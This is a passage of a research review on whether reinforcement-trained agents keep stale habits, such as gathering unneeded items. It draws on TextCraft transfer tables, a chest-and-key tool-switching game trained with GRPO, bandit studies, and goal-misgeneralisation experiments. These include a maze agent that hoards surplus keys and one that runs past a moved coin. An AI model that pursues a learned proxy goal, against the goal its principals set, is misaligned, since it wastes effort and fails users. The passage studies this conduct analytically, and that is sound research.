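| Easy tasks | 97.6 | 49.4 | 76.9 | 98.2 | 47.4 | 76.4 |
| Hard tasks | 95.0 | 42.2 | 72.3 | 99.3 | 57.3 | 81.3 |
| Both, mixed | 93.9 | 47.4 | 73.9 | 95.2 | 52.3 | 80.9 |
| Easy, then hard | 93.9 | 52.9 | 76.3 | 98.7 | 64.0 | 83.8 |
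| Hard, then easy | 97.8 | 40.1 | 73.0 | 99.8 | 57.0 | 81.4 |

Training on easy tasks alone raised the larger model's success rate on hard tasks from 16.0% to 47.4%. Hard tasks need different and usually longer command sequences than easy ones, so the agents had not simply memorised short sequences.

Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order gave the larger model its best result, 83.8%, but the smaller model did slightly better when trained on easy tasks alone. The larger model's advantage over mixed training is also uncertain because the table appears to contain an error. Its mixed-training scores of 95.2% on easy tasks and 52.3% on hard ones should average 76.8% when weighted by the number of test tasks, not the reported 80.9%. The 80.9% figure also appears in two other tables, so the mistake is probably in the separate scores for easy and hard tasks.

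The smaller model learned less from hard tasks than from easy ones, even when tested on hard tasks. GRPO may explain this, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the smaller model succeeds on 2.3% of attempts at hard tasks, only about 17% of its groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with about 75% for the larger model, which succeeds on 16.0%. These are rough estimates that treat all hard tasks as equally difficult.

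### From TextCraft to other environments

Xi and colleagues then tested each trained agent in the four environments it had not trained in. The performance of the agents trained in TextCraft changed as follows.

| Tested in | 3B, before → after | 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.3 → 14.5 | 28.6 → 38.3 |
| SearchQA | 23.7 → 22.2 | 31.2 → 32.2 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 → 11.0 | 26.6 → 31.5 |
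| BabyAI | 61.8 → 63.7 | 67.0 → 78.0 |
| Average change | −0.66 | +6.65 |

According to the paper, agents trained in TextCraft and BabyAI "may struggle to generalize". The TextCraft results support this only for the smaller model, and only weakly, since its change of −0.66 is close to zero. The larger model's average transfer of +6.65 is the highest of any 7-billion-parameter agent in the study, ahead of agents trained in SearchQA (+5.91), WebShop (+4.75), ALFWorld (+3.13) and BabyAI (−3.23).

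Little of what carries over is likely to be knowledge of crafting. The largest gain was in BabyAI, but training in WebShop, SearchQA or ALFWorld also raised the larger model's BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. Practice at any task with many turns may teach a model to write valid commands, read the replies and keep going. The gain of 4.9 points in ALFWorld is more distinctive, because agents trained in WebShop and SearchQA got worse there. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five features that the researchers recorded. For example, both reward only the final result and reject any command that isn't exactly right.

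The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.6% on TextCraft in the 2026 study and 42% in *AgentGym-RL*, although the weights were the same. A change in testing method can therefore shift a score by more than the average effect of transfer. Comparisons within the 2026 study avoid this problem, but each appears to rest on a single training run.

Training in BabyAI transferred worst. After it, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and that the agent came to depend on this list. Without one, it failed to choose valid actions.

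Relying on a list of available actions helped the agent in training and may have contributed to its lower score in WebShop, but something about this particular model and WebShop must have mattered too. Like WebShop, TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the available actions, yet the same agent improved by 5.6 points in TextCraft and 1.6 in ALFWorld. After the same kind of training, the smaller model improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop and did worse in ALFWorld.

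Even if the explanation is right, the fall is a loss of capability and not goal misgeneralisation in the sense of Shah and colleagues.

### Training in one environment after another

A model could also lose a habit when it later learns something else. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments, and report that it mostly kept what it had learned in the first.

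Crafting skill largely survives later training on unrelated tasks, though some is lost. Success in TextCraft was 80.9% after training there alone, and fell to 77.0% after further training in WebShop, 76.5% after ALFWorld, 74.9% after BabyAI and 71.6% after SearchQA. Agents that began in WebShop kept their skill better and never lost more than 1.5 points. Even so, the lowest TextCraft score is far above the untrained 33.6%, so a gathering habit acquired along with crafting skill might survive too.

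Training in another environment before TextCraft sometimes helped. An agent that trained in BabyAI first scored 86.0% on TextCraft, the highest in the study, compared with 80.9% for training in TextCraft alone. Agents that started in SearchQA or ALFWorld scored slightly below 80.9%.

Training in BabyAI lowered the agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, and later training in TextCraft, an unrelated task, only partly reversed the drop, raising the score to 18.0. When the BabyAI-trained agent trained in WebShop itself instead, it reached 83.6. BabyAI training also lowered the WebShop score when it came after TextCraft, from 38.3 to 23.0.

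This suggests that training on more crafting goals might not remove a habit of collecting surplus items, while training on goals that penalise the habit might remove it quickly. It is only an analogy, because the problem in WebShop was poor performance, not surplus collecting.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in the five environments one after another. This worked about as well as training on a random mixture of the five. The order made little difference to the final scores, though they tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

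### How trained agents fail

To find out why trained agents failed, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight categories: misread instructions, guessing, invalid actions, wrong priorities among constraints, confirmation bias, inconsistent memory, logic or arithmetic errors, and stopping wrongly.

Confirmation bias accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. This category covers agents that become sure, without checking, that they have found the answer or finished a key step, and agents that force other clues to fit. Xi and colleagues conclude that agents tend to become overconfident after training. However, the published breakdown covers only trained agents, in familiar and unfamiliar environments, so it does not establish that training caused the overconfidence.

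Of the eight failure categories, inconsistent memory is closest to needless gathering because it includes repeating completed steps. In WebShop, it accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. An agent that fetched the same log three times because it forgot the first two would probably count here. But an agent that took one unneeded log at the start, without having forgotten anything, fits none of the categories well. If it then crafted its target, it would not appear in the analysis, since GPT-5-mini was given only failures.

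Training in one environment can improve how an agent searches in another, but it does not always do so. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into WebShop's search bar and got irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and found the right item. By contrast, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending almost the same query to the SearchQA search engine without refining it.

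### Repeated search routes

In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a household agent on expert records, without reinforcement learning. They then had it search for objects in homes with layouts similar to those in training but with the objects moved, and examined its routes as well as its success. In 84.5% of searches, the agent went through the rooms in a sequence it had learned in training.

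This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a trained agent can repeat an old routine when the situation has changed. The agent was trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show that training with reward would have the same effect.

Repeating a route can also be reasonable. An agent that doesn't know where the mug is has good reason to start where mugs usually were, and it goes wrong only if it ignores what it sees on the way. Bae and colleagues note that more than half of the failures happened on familiar routes, but 84.5% of all searches used such routes, so most failures would happen on them even if the routes did no harm.

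Like the fine-tuned agent, GPT-4o-mini with no training for the task produced few distinct action sequences as the homes changed. Its ratio of distinct sequences to searches was 0.21, compared with 0.5 for the method Bae and colleagues propose.

That method leaves the weights alone and changes how the agent chooses where to look. A language model writes down guesses about the home, such as that cups are usually in cabinets, and a program turns these into a probability for each location. The language model then imagines what the agent might see at each candidate location. The program picks the location with the highest expected information gain,

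IG(a) = E[H(b) − H(b′)],

where b is the present set of probabilities, b′ is the set after looking in location a, and H is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many places. In ALFWorld the method succeeded in 85.3% of unfamiliar homes, compared with 71.6% for an agent with supervised fine-tuning alone. A learned routine therefore need not determine what an agent does if other software helps to choose its actions. The model might well return to its old routes without that help.

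The supervised agent succeeded in 79.3% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar homes and 71.6% in unfamiliar ones. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that it coped fairly well with new homes, and would not learn how rigidly such an agent can search.

### What saved attempts could reveal

The same problem affects every transfer score for agents trained in TextCraft. If needless gathering carried over to a new environment, the change in an agent's score would be

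change = G − h × L,

where G is the gain from better general skill, h is the increase in the share of attempts with needless gathering, and L is how much such gathering lowers the score. The larger model's average of +6.65 could mean a gain of 6.65 with no habit, or a gain of 8 with a habit that cost 1.35. With 20 turns allowed in testing, L may well be close to zero.

An agent that starts every crafting task by taking logs would have no way to show this habit in some other environments. WebShop, for example, allows only searching and clicking, so a good score there doesn't rule out even frequent needless gathering in TextCraft.

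Average turn counts are not much better as evidence. Xi and colleagues point to shorter attempts after training as a sign of more goal-directed exploration. But failed attempts often last until the turn limit, so the average falls when agents fail less, even if successful attempts get no shorter. For example, if successful TextCraft attempts took 6 turns and failed ones took 20, raising the success rate from 34% to 81% would lower the average from about 15 turns to about 9.

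Anyone who has saved the attempts could measure needless gathering directly. For each TextCraft task, a program can work back from the target through the recipes to find the smallest amount rᵢ of each raw material that the agent needs. It can then add up the amount gᵢ that the agent took and compute the excess:

E = Σᵢ max(0, gᵢ − rᵢ).

If a target needs one log and the agent takes three logs and a diamond, the excess is 3. The two extra logs may come from a misread quantity, but the diamond has nothing to do with the target, so the two kinds of waste need different explanations. If a recipe accepts any kind of planks, the program has to accept any suitable log.

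It would be useful to compare the untrained and trained models on the same tasks by counting how often each takes a log when the target contains no wood. If 40 of the 100 test tasks have such targets, eight attempts at each give 320 attempts per model. If the untrained model takes a needless log in 5% of them, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, or more if attempts at the same task resemble one another. A rise to 10% would probably be detectable, but a rise to 6% would not.

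The attempts also include the model's reasoning before each command, so a researcher could check whether the model collected an unneeded log after misreading a recipe, such as one of the distractors in the prompt, or without stating a reason. The viewer in *AgentGym-RL* already replays attempts step by step, showing the reasoning, the commands and the game's replies. The unneeded logs should vary with the recipes if the model is misreading them, but not if it collects logs by default.

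Every TextCraft target has to be made from something, so these records can't show what the agent does when its goal requires no gathering. BabyAI can help show this. The scores in *AgentGym-RL* imply that 55 of its 90 BabyAI test tasks only ask the agent to go to something, such as a yellow ball. The agent can also pick things up, but that doesn't help with such a task unless an object blocks the way. If Xi and colleagues used the same 90 tasks, they have 440 attempts at the go-to tasks from each trained agent and from the untrained model.

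If agents picked up more objects after TextCraft training, that would suggest a tendency to gather had spread beyond crafting. The evidence would be stronger if agents trained in WebShop and SearchQA, where there is nothing to collect, showed no such increase. A lack of pickups would be less informative, because a habit of taking logs at the start of crafting tasks might never extend to a ball in a grid world.

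## Small language models whose familiar rule stops working

Counting needless logs before and after training would show whether a habit had grown. But with a pretrained model, a researcher can't know how often the familiar behaviour appeared in the original training data. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training small language models from scratch on games they wrote themselves. The models learn that a key opens a locked chest, then sometimes encounter a chest that no key will open.

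### The chest, the key and the hammer

The agent plays short text puzzles. One to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. The agent picks up tools, uses them on obstacles and leaves once the exit is clear. It earns a reward of 1 if it leaves within a limited number of moves and 0 otherwise.

Each obstacle has a default tool, such as the key for the chest. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always works. A failed attempt returns "nothing" in both worlds, so one failure with the key doesn't show whether the world has changed. The hammer is familiar because it is the default tool for another obstacle.

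Suppose a share ν of chests follow the changed rule. After the key has failed k times, the probability that this chest is one of them is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ),

because a normal chest resists k tries with probability 0.2ᵏ, while a changed chest resists every time. If the agent has one try left, the hammer succeeds with probability π(k) and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π(k)). The two are equal when π(k) is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Above that threshold, the hammer is the better bet. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, the figures are as follows.

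| Failures of the key | Probability that the rule has changed | Key succeeds on the last try | Hammer succeeds on the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The training data came from a scripted Bayesian player that applied the formula but did not always make the better bet. It chose tools with probabilities that matched its beliefs, so after two failures it took the hammer 57% of the time. The researchers generated 9 million of its games in a language of 108 tokens and trained small GPT models, most with 10.7 million parameters, only on these games. Because every probability in the game was known, they could compare each model's choice of tool with the ideal belief at the same point.

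### From hedging to deciding

The models then trained with GRPO, usually for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. The table gives the probability of choosing the hammer rather than the key.

| Rule and evidence | Ideal belief | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 5% of the time, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Changes 5% of the time, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
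| Changes 30% of the time, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before GRPO, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player had. After it, their choices moved towards the better bet, whether or not that was the key. Reward might have been expected to make them favour the key more overall, since most successful games are won with it.

The reward explains this, because it favours the better bet and gives no credit for an accurate belief in itself. After two failures, an agent that always takes the hammer wins 57% of the time, compared with only about 47% for one that takes it 57% of the time. GRPO's group baseline also cancels the many easy wins shared by every attempt in a group. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

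So a behaviour that precedes most rewards does not necessarily become hard to unlearn. In these runs, however, the models already used the hammer fairly often before reward training began.

### When the model almost never tries the hammer

To make the switch rare, the researchers mixed in games by a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to help under the move limits used in reward training. Depending on the mixture, a switch after two failures occurred in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions in the data. At each of seven levels of rarity, they trained ten base models with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts.

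When the data showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When the data showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training strengthened the habit of using the key. It cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, for example from about 0.4% to 0.3% or 0.2%. The difference would be hard to notice in play, but the model would try the better action even less often.

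*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a related effect in models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, also pretrained on known data. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others. The study used mathematics problems, so it supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about games.

In most runs of the chest game, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine tested rules or none of them. It learned none in 138 of the 210 runs, all nine in 53, and some in 19. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

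In such a run, the model evidently learns something more general than "use the hammer on the chest". Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one pattern, in which the other tool is worth trying after the usual one fails, and that success on any rule strengthens this pattern. They have not checked this by examining the models' internals.

### Counting the groups that succeed

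Two runs with the same settings could end on opposite sides, so the researchers looked for something that would predict the outcome. A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. Let qᵢ be the chance that a single attempt at problem i does so, N the number of attempts in a group, and r the number of times the model sees each problem. The expected number of successful groups in the whole run is

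D = Σᵢ r × (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ).

All of this can be calculated from the original model before training starts. In a fit to 400 runs, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch on most rules. The chance was about one in ten with 10 such groups and about nine in ten with 80.

The count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts, as a rough calculation shows. About one problem in 20 has a changed rule, and on half of those the move limit allows two tries with the key and one with the hammer. Suppose that one attempt in 23 switches to the hammer after two tries with the key.

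| Attempts per group | Groups in 102,400 attempts | Groups where switching could win | Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 104 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 81 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 38 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

Larger groups nearly always contain a winner when the rule has changed, but there are fewer of them, and a second winner in the same group adds little.

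The count also shows that the 90 runs failed partly because they had too few attempts. When the researchers tried again at 1 switch in 232 decisions, with four and eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, against a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have an even chance of learning it.

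Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. When the researchers split the budget for one long run into eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded for 3 of 10 base models, compared with 9 of 10 for the single long run. When training continued, 21 of 30 failed runs learned the switch, so the hardened habit was reversible, at least in this game.

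The researchers also tested twelve variations of the training recipe, including changes to the learning rate, optimiser and model size. The number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the threshold changed. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Changing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference.

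### Applying the count to gathering

Suppose a model trained on pickaxe tasks also gets some tasks that require drinking from a lake, with too few moves to collect wood first. If the model walks straight to the lake in 1 of 200 attempts, about 4% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a success. It would need roughly 900 lake groups to get 35 with at least one success. If it already walks straight there half the time, 36 groups would probably be enough.

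The figure of 35 is specific to the chest game and its training recipe, so the comparison between the two cases matters more than the exact numbers. A pretrained language model told to drink from a lake probably starts much closer to the second case than the first. If so, training with reward should make it less likely to collect wood on the way, provided that the detour lowers its reward.

The scripted players had 20 moves to leave the room in the chest game, enough for every attempt to win. Keeping that limit for reward training would have created the same problem as in short TextCraft tasks, where collecting a useless log carries no penalty, so the researchers cut it to between four and seven moves.

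If gathering only when needed is also a general, all-or-nothing skill, a model might learn it for every goal in one training run and for none in another run with the same settings. A single published model would then be weak evidence of what the training method usually does.

### Repetition in pretrained models

The chest models are far smaller than the agents in the crafting studies and were trained only on the game. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied larger, pretrained models, Google's Gemma2, in a simpler setting. The model has 50 turns to earn as much reward as possible by choosing among coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average.

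To measure repetition, researchers gave the models histories of random play in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then recorded the next choice. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, but it had a different weakness, a strong preference for the best button it had tried so far.

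Reinforcement fine-tuning weakened the smaller model's habit of choosing the button that appeared most often in its history. With ten repetitions or fewer, the share of choices going to that button fell from 70% to 35%. Most of the difference went to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, whose share rose from 8% to 35%. With many repetitions, the bias remained high. The model also tried more of the available buttons by the end of training. Its coverage was lower at 10,000 updates than at the start, but had risen by 12% at 30,000.

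This agrees with the chest game, where reward reduced a habit that the model could already break. It doesn't show what happens to a habit that reward produced, because the model tended to copy frequent buttons before reinforcement. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining or from the limited ability of small models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on similar games, some by imitation and some by reward, and found a less encouraging pattern. Average results improved to roughly the level of standard algorithms, but the trained agents were more likely than the untrained ones to stop exploring too early and then do very badly. Agents rewarded for copying one such algorithm outperformed it on average by giving up on options sooner after a few poor results.

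The two studies used different models and measures, so they may not conflict. In a 50-turn game, settling early on a good option usually works well, and reward may reinforce this behaviour even though it sometimes fails badly.

Larger language models aren't necessarily better at setting aside familiar rules. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can rewrite rules such as "Wall is Stop". They compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct move under the current rules and to the familiar move, which ordinary expectations would suggest. When the rules were described in plain language, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 favoured the familiar move by 0.18, a stronger bias than in the 8-billion-parameter version. When the same rules were written as code, the larger model favoured the correct move by 0.29. These models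 had not been trained by reinforcement in the game, so the results describe them before any such fine-tuning.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained model with public checkpoints from several stages of training, on their own game. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time for obstacles with a weak association and 74% of the time for those with a strong one. It won only 60% of complete games in the normal world, mostly because it gave invalid commands, and the researchers could not run reward training on it. It is unknown whether the count of successful groups holds for a model of that size.

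### When the goal changes and the rule stays

In the chest game, the goal is always to leave the room, but the rule about which tool works changes, and repeated failures give the agent evidence of the change. When the goal changes for an agent in the habit of collecting wood, chopping a tree still works as well as before. The agent gets no error message and has to work out from the new instruction that it should stop.

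Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions using outcome devaluation, which makes an outcome worthless after a subject has learned to earn it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how this could be done with a language-model agent, for instance by telling it that the outcome no longer has any value. A goal-directed action should then stop, while a habit should continue. The chest study doesn't include this test, since leaving the room is worth 1 throughout.

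Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, come closer. They took moments from recorded play in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. They kept the history and surroundings but replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. In one case, the agent was holding a phone beside a drawer, and the new task was to put two phones in the safe. They measured how often Qwen3-4B chose the recorded action anyway, before and after 200 GRPO updates.

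| Environment | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO with swapped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

After reward training, the model more often continued with an action that suited the old goal but not the new one. In some of the ALFWorld cases, it picked up the wrong kind of object. This is the most direct evidence here that reward can make behaviour depend less on the stated goal. Imitation through supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect in two environments, raising the same model's figure to 21.1% in ALFWorld and 10.2% in ScienceWorld, but the figure fell slightly in WebShop.

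Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from it about gathering. Responses without a valid action count as not repeating the old one, so part of the increase in repetition may come from the trained model formatting its answers more reliably. The test covers only the next action, and an agent could correct some of these errors later. The history also shows an agent in the middle of the old task, which may prompt the model to continue it. An agent that starts beside a tree with a new goal and an empty inventory has no unfinished task to continue.

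Stating the goal correctly did not prevent the error. In the phone example, a model fine-tuned on examples that began by restating the task wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone in the drawer. Schmied and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 wrote and what it did. In 64% of the cases where its written calculation correctly identified the best button to try, it instead chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

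The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. During GRPO, the training program copied some of the below-average responses, paired each copy with a different task and kept its negative advantage. This made those responses less likely under the new task too. The model then repeated old actions less often, and success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and by about 4 points in the other two environments. But in all three, the model still repeated the old action more often than it had before any reward training.

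## Image-based agents whose rewarded goal changes

Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced the written task but left the history of the old one visible. Image-based agents allow a different kind of control because they never receive a goal in words. They are small neural networks that take a game's pixels as input and start training from random weights. What they pursue must therefore come from the rewards they received in training and the network's built-in biases.

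### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest published analogue of needless gathering. An agent explores a maze that contains keys and locked chests. It picks up keys by walking over them, and if it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys, so keys have the same role here as logs in TextCraft.

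The researchers trained the agent with PPO in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the training mazes the keys run out first, so each extra key opens one more chest and the agent can't collect too many. In the test mazes, half the keys are useless because there are no chests left for them to open.

In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it also tried to reach the key icons in the inventory display at the top right of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this because keys give more frequent feedback than opened chests and were correlated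 with reward in training.

They show that the agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but don't report how many surplus keys it collected. Surplus keys alone would not lower the reward, because an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, only later. The shortfall must come from chests that the agent never opened, perhaps because it was stuck at the inventory display, or from mazes with fewer chests to open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the game with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open at most 3 chests in both, which makes the rewards easier to compare.

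### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end and missed it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If crafting agents behaved similarly, including a small share of goals that need no wood might be enough to greatly reduce needless wood gathering, provided that such gathering lowered the reward on those goals as clearly as missing the coin did in CoinRun.

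The CoinRun agent's value predictions had a related fault. They rose near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a crafting game, a value model trained only on examples where wood led to success might likewise overrate an unneeded log. PPO would then lose its possible advantage over GRPO in distinguishing useful from useless gathering.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute goal, such as running to the end, when that goal and the intended one rarely call for different behaviour. Let α be the share of training levels in which they do. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. Training that ends within ε of the best possible reward may therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. Whether it does depends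 on the network and the training method.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent pursues the substitute goal, the adversary will keep choosing levels that expose it. In theory, this rules out the failure. In grid-world experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. In a crafting game, the adversary would look for the goals on which collecting an unneeded log reduces the reward most.

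An agent can also lose a habit of gathering too much once the habit reduces its reward. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and received almost no reward for a long time. Training continued throughout, and the agent eventually learned to stop chopping when few trees remained. It usually left between 6 and 9 standing, compared with about 10 before it had learned to chop.

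### Loss of skill

An agent that does badly after a change may simply have lost its skill. In an early example, *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) kept the reward the same but changed the number and appearance of objects. One PPO agent had a Crafter score of 14.6 in its training worlds, which had about 764 trees and 3 zombies, but scored 3.0 in worlds with about 52 trees and 60 zombies.

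The agent's score may have fallen because it died early or failed to find resources, so the fall doesn't show that it was pursuing the wrong goal. The hard worlds would also lower a well-adapted agent's score, and the researchers trained no such agent there for comparison. When they changed only the look of trees, stones, cows and other objects, the score of the same kind of agent fell from 10.5 to 7.3. An agent that doesn't recognise a tree will gather too little wood, which is the opposite of what a default tendency to gather would produce. The keys agent, by contrast, found its way to the keys competently, which is why its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

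Stanić and colleagues also hid the inventory display in the ordinary game, and the PPO agent's score fell from 10.3 to 6.9. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, so it evidently used the display to choose its actions. Any gathering habits it had probably depended on what it was carrying.

### Changing the rewarded object

Brown and Young (2026) changed the reward itself in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, whereas the keys experiment kept the reward the same and changed the world. Their agent moves through an 8-by-8-cell maze to reach a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.1, and the episode stops after 200 steps.

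Each training stage was 3 million steps of PPO with one goal object, in a new maze every episode. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for a single stage, one for each object. They then trained eight copies of each agent for a second stage, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents, whose training also involved unrewarded objects, brought the total to 298.

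For the test, the researchers put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. They added the colour green and two new shapes, none of which had been part of a goal. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs.

Training does not determine which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer, so its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young fitted a preference score to every object for each agent, using the formula

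P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

With equal scores, each object has an even chance. With a lead of 1, A has a 73% chance. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, averaged over the larger set of agents, not just the 108. An agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds will therefore usually prefer crosses to diamonds. This consistency doesn't show that the agent has a goal in Ngo and colleagues' stronger sense, which requires choosing actions by predicting their outcomes.

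The scores also include the option of reaching neither object, which is set at zero. Most objects scored below zero, so the agents had not learned to pursue every object they saw, although those trained on a wider range of features pursued more objects.

### What survived the second stage

Brown and Young measure how much an agent values a feature, such as blue, by averaging its scores for all objects with that feature. Agents kept values from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. Across all two-stage agents, a feature that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

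When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Because of this inhibition, the order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature but made little difference otherwise.

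Shapes generally influenced later choices more than colours did. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces that preference to which colour channel the agent happens to use to detect its goal, and reports that about 1 in 500 agents are outliers. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their averages over many sequences are more reliable than any single example.

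The second-stage mazes for the 108 agents contained only the new goal and no blue diamonds, so a lingering preference for blue diamonds did not reduce their reward. By contrast, a Crafter agent with a new goal of drinking from a lake still has trees in view, and chopping them takes time. The maze results show that new training does not automatically erase an old preference, but they don't show how well the preference would survive if it reduced the reward.

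### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young account for these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, which determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the maze contains only one object, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−v).

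The model then simulates training by changing the ten numbers in the direction that increases reward. A bonus for randomness, with strength τ, keeps the goal's value from rising above 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the limit is 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If a stage continues until the goal reaches this limit, the value of feature f changes by

(1/τ − v) × k(f, goal) / k(goal, goal),

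where v is the goal's value before the stage. The number k, also fitted to the data, measures how strongly training on the goal affects a feature, and k(goal, goal) is the sum for the goal's own two features.

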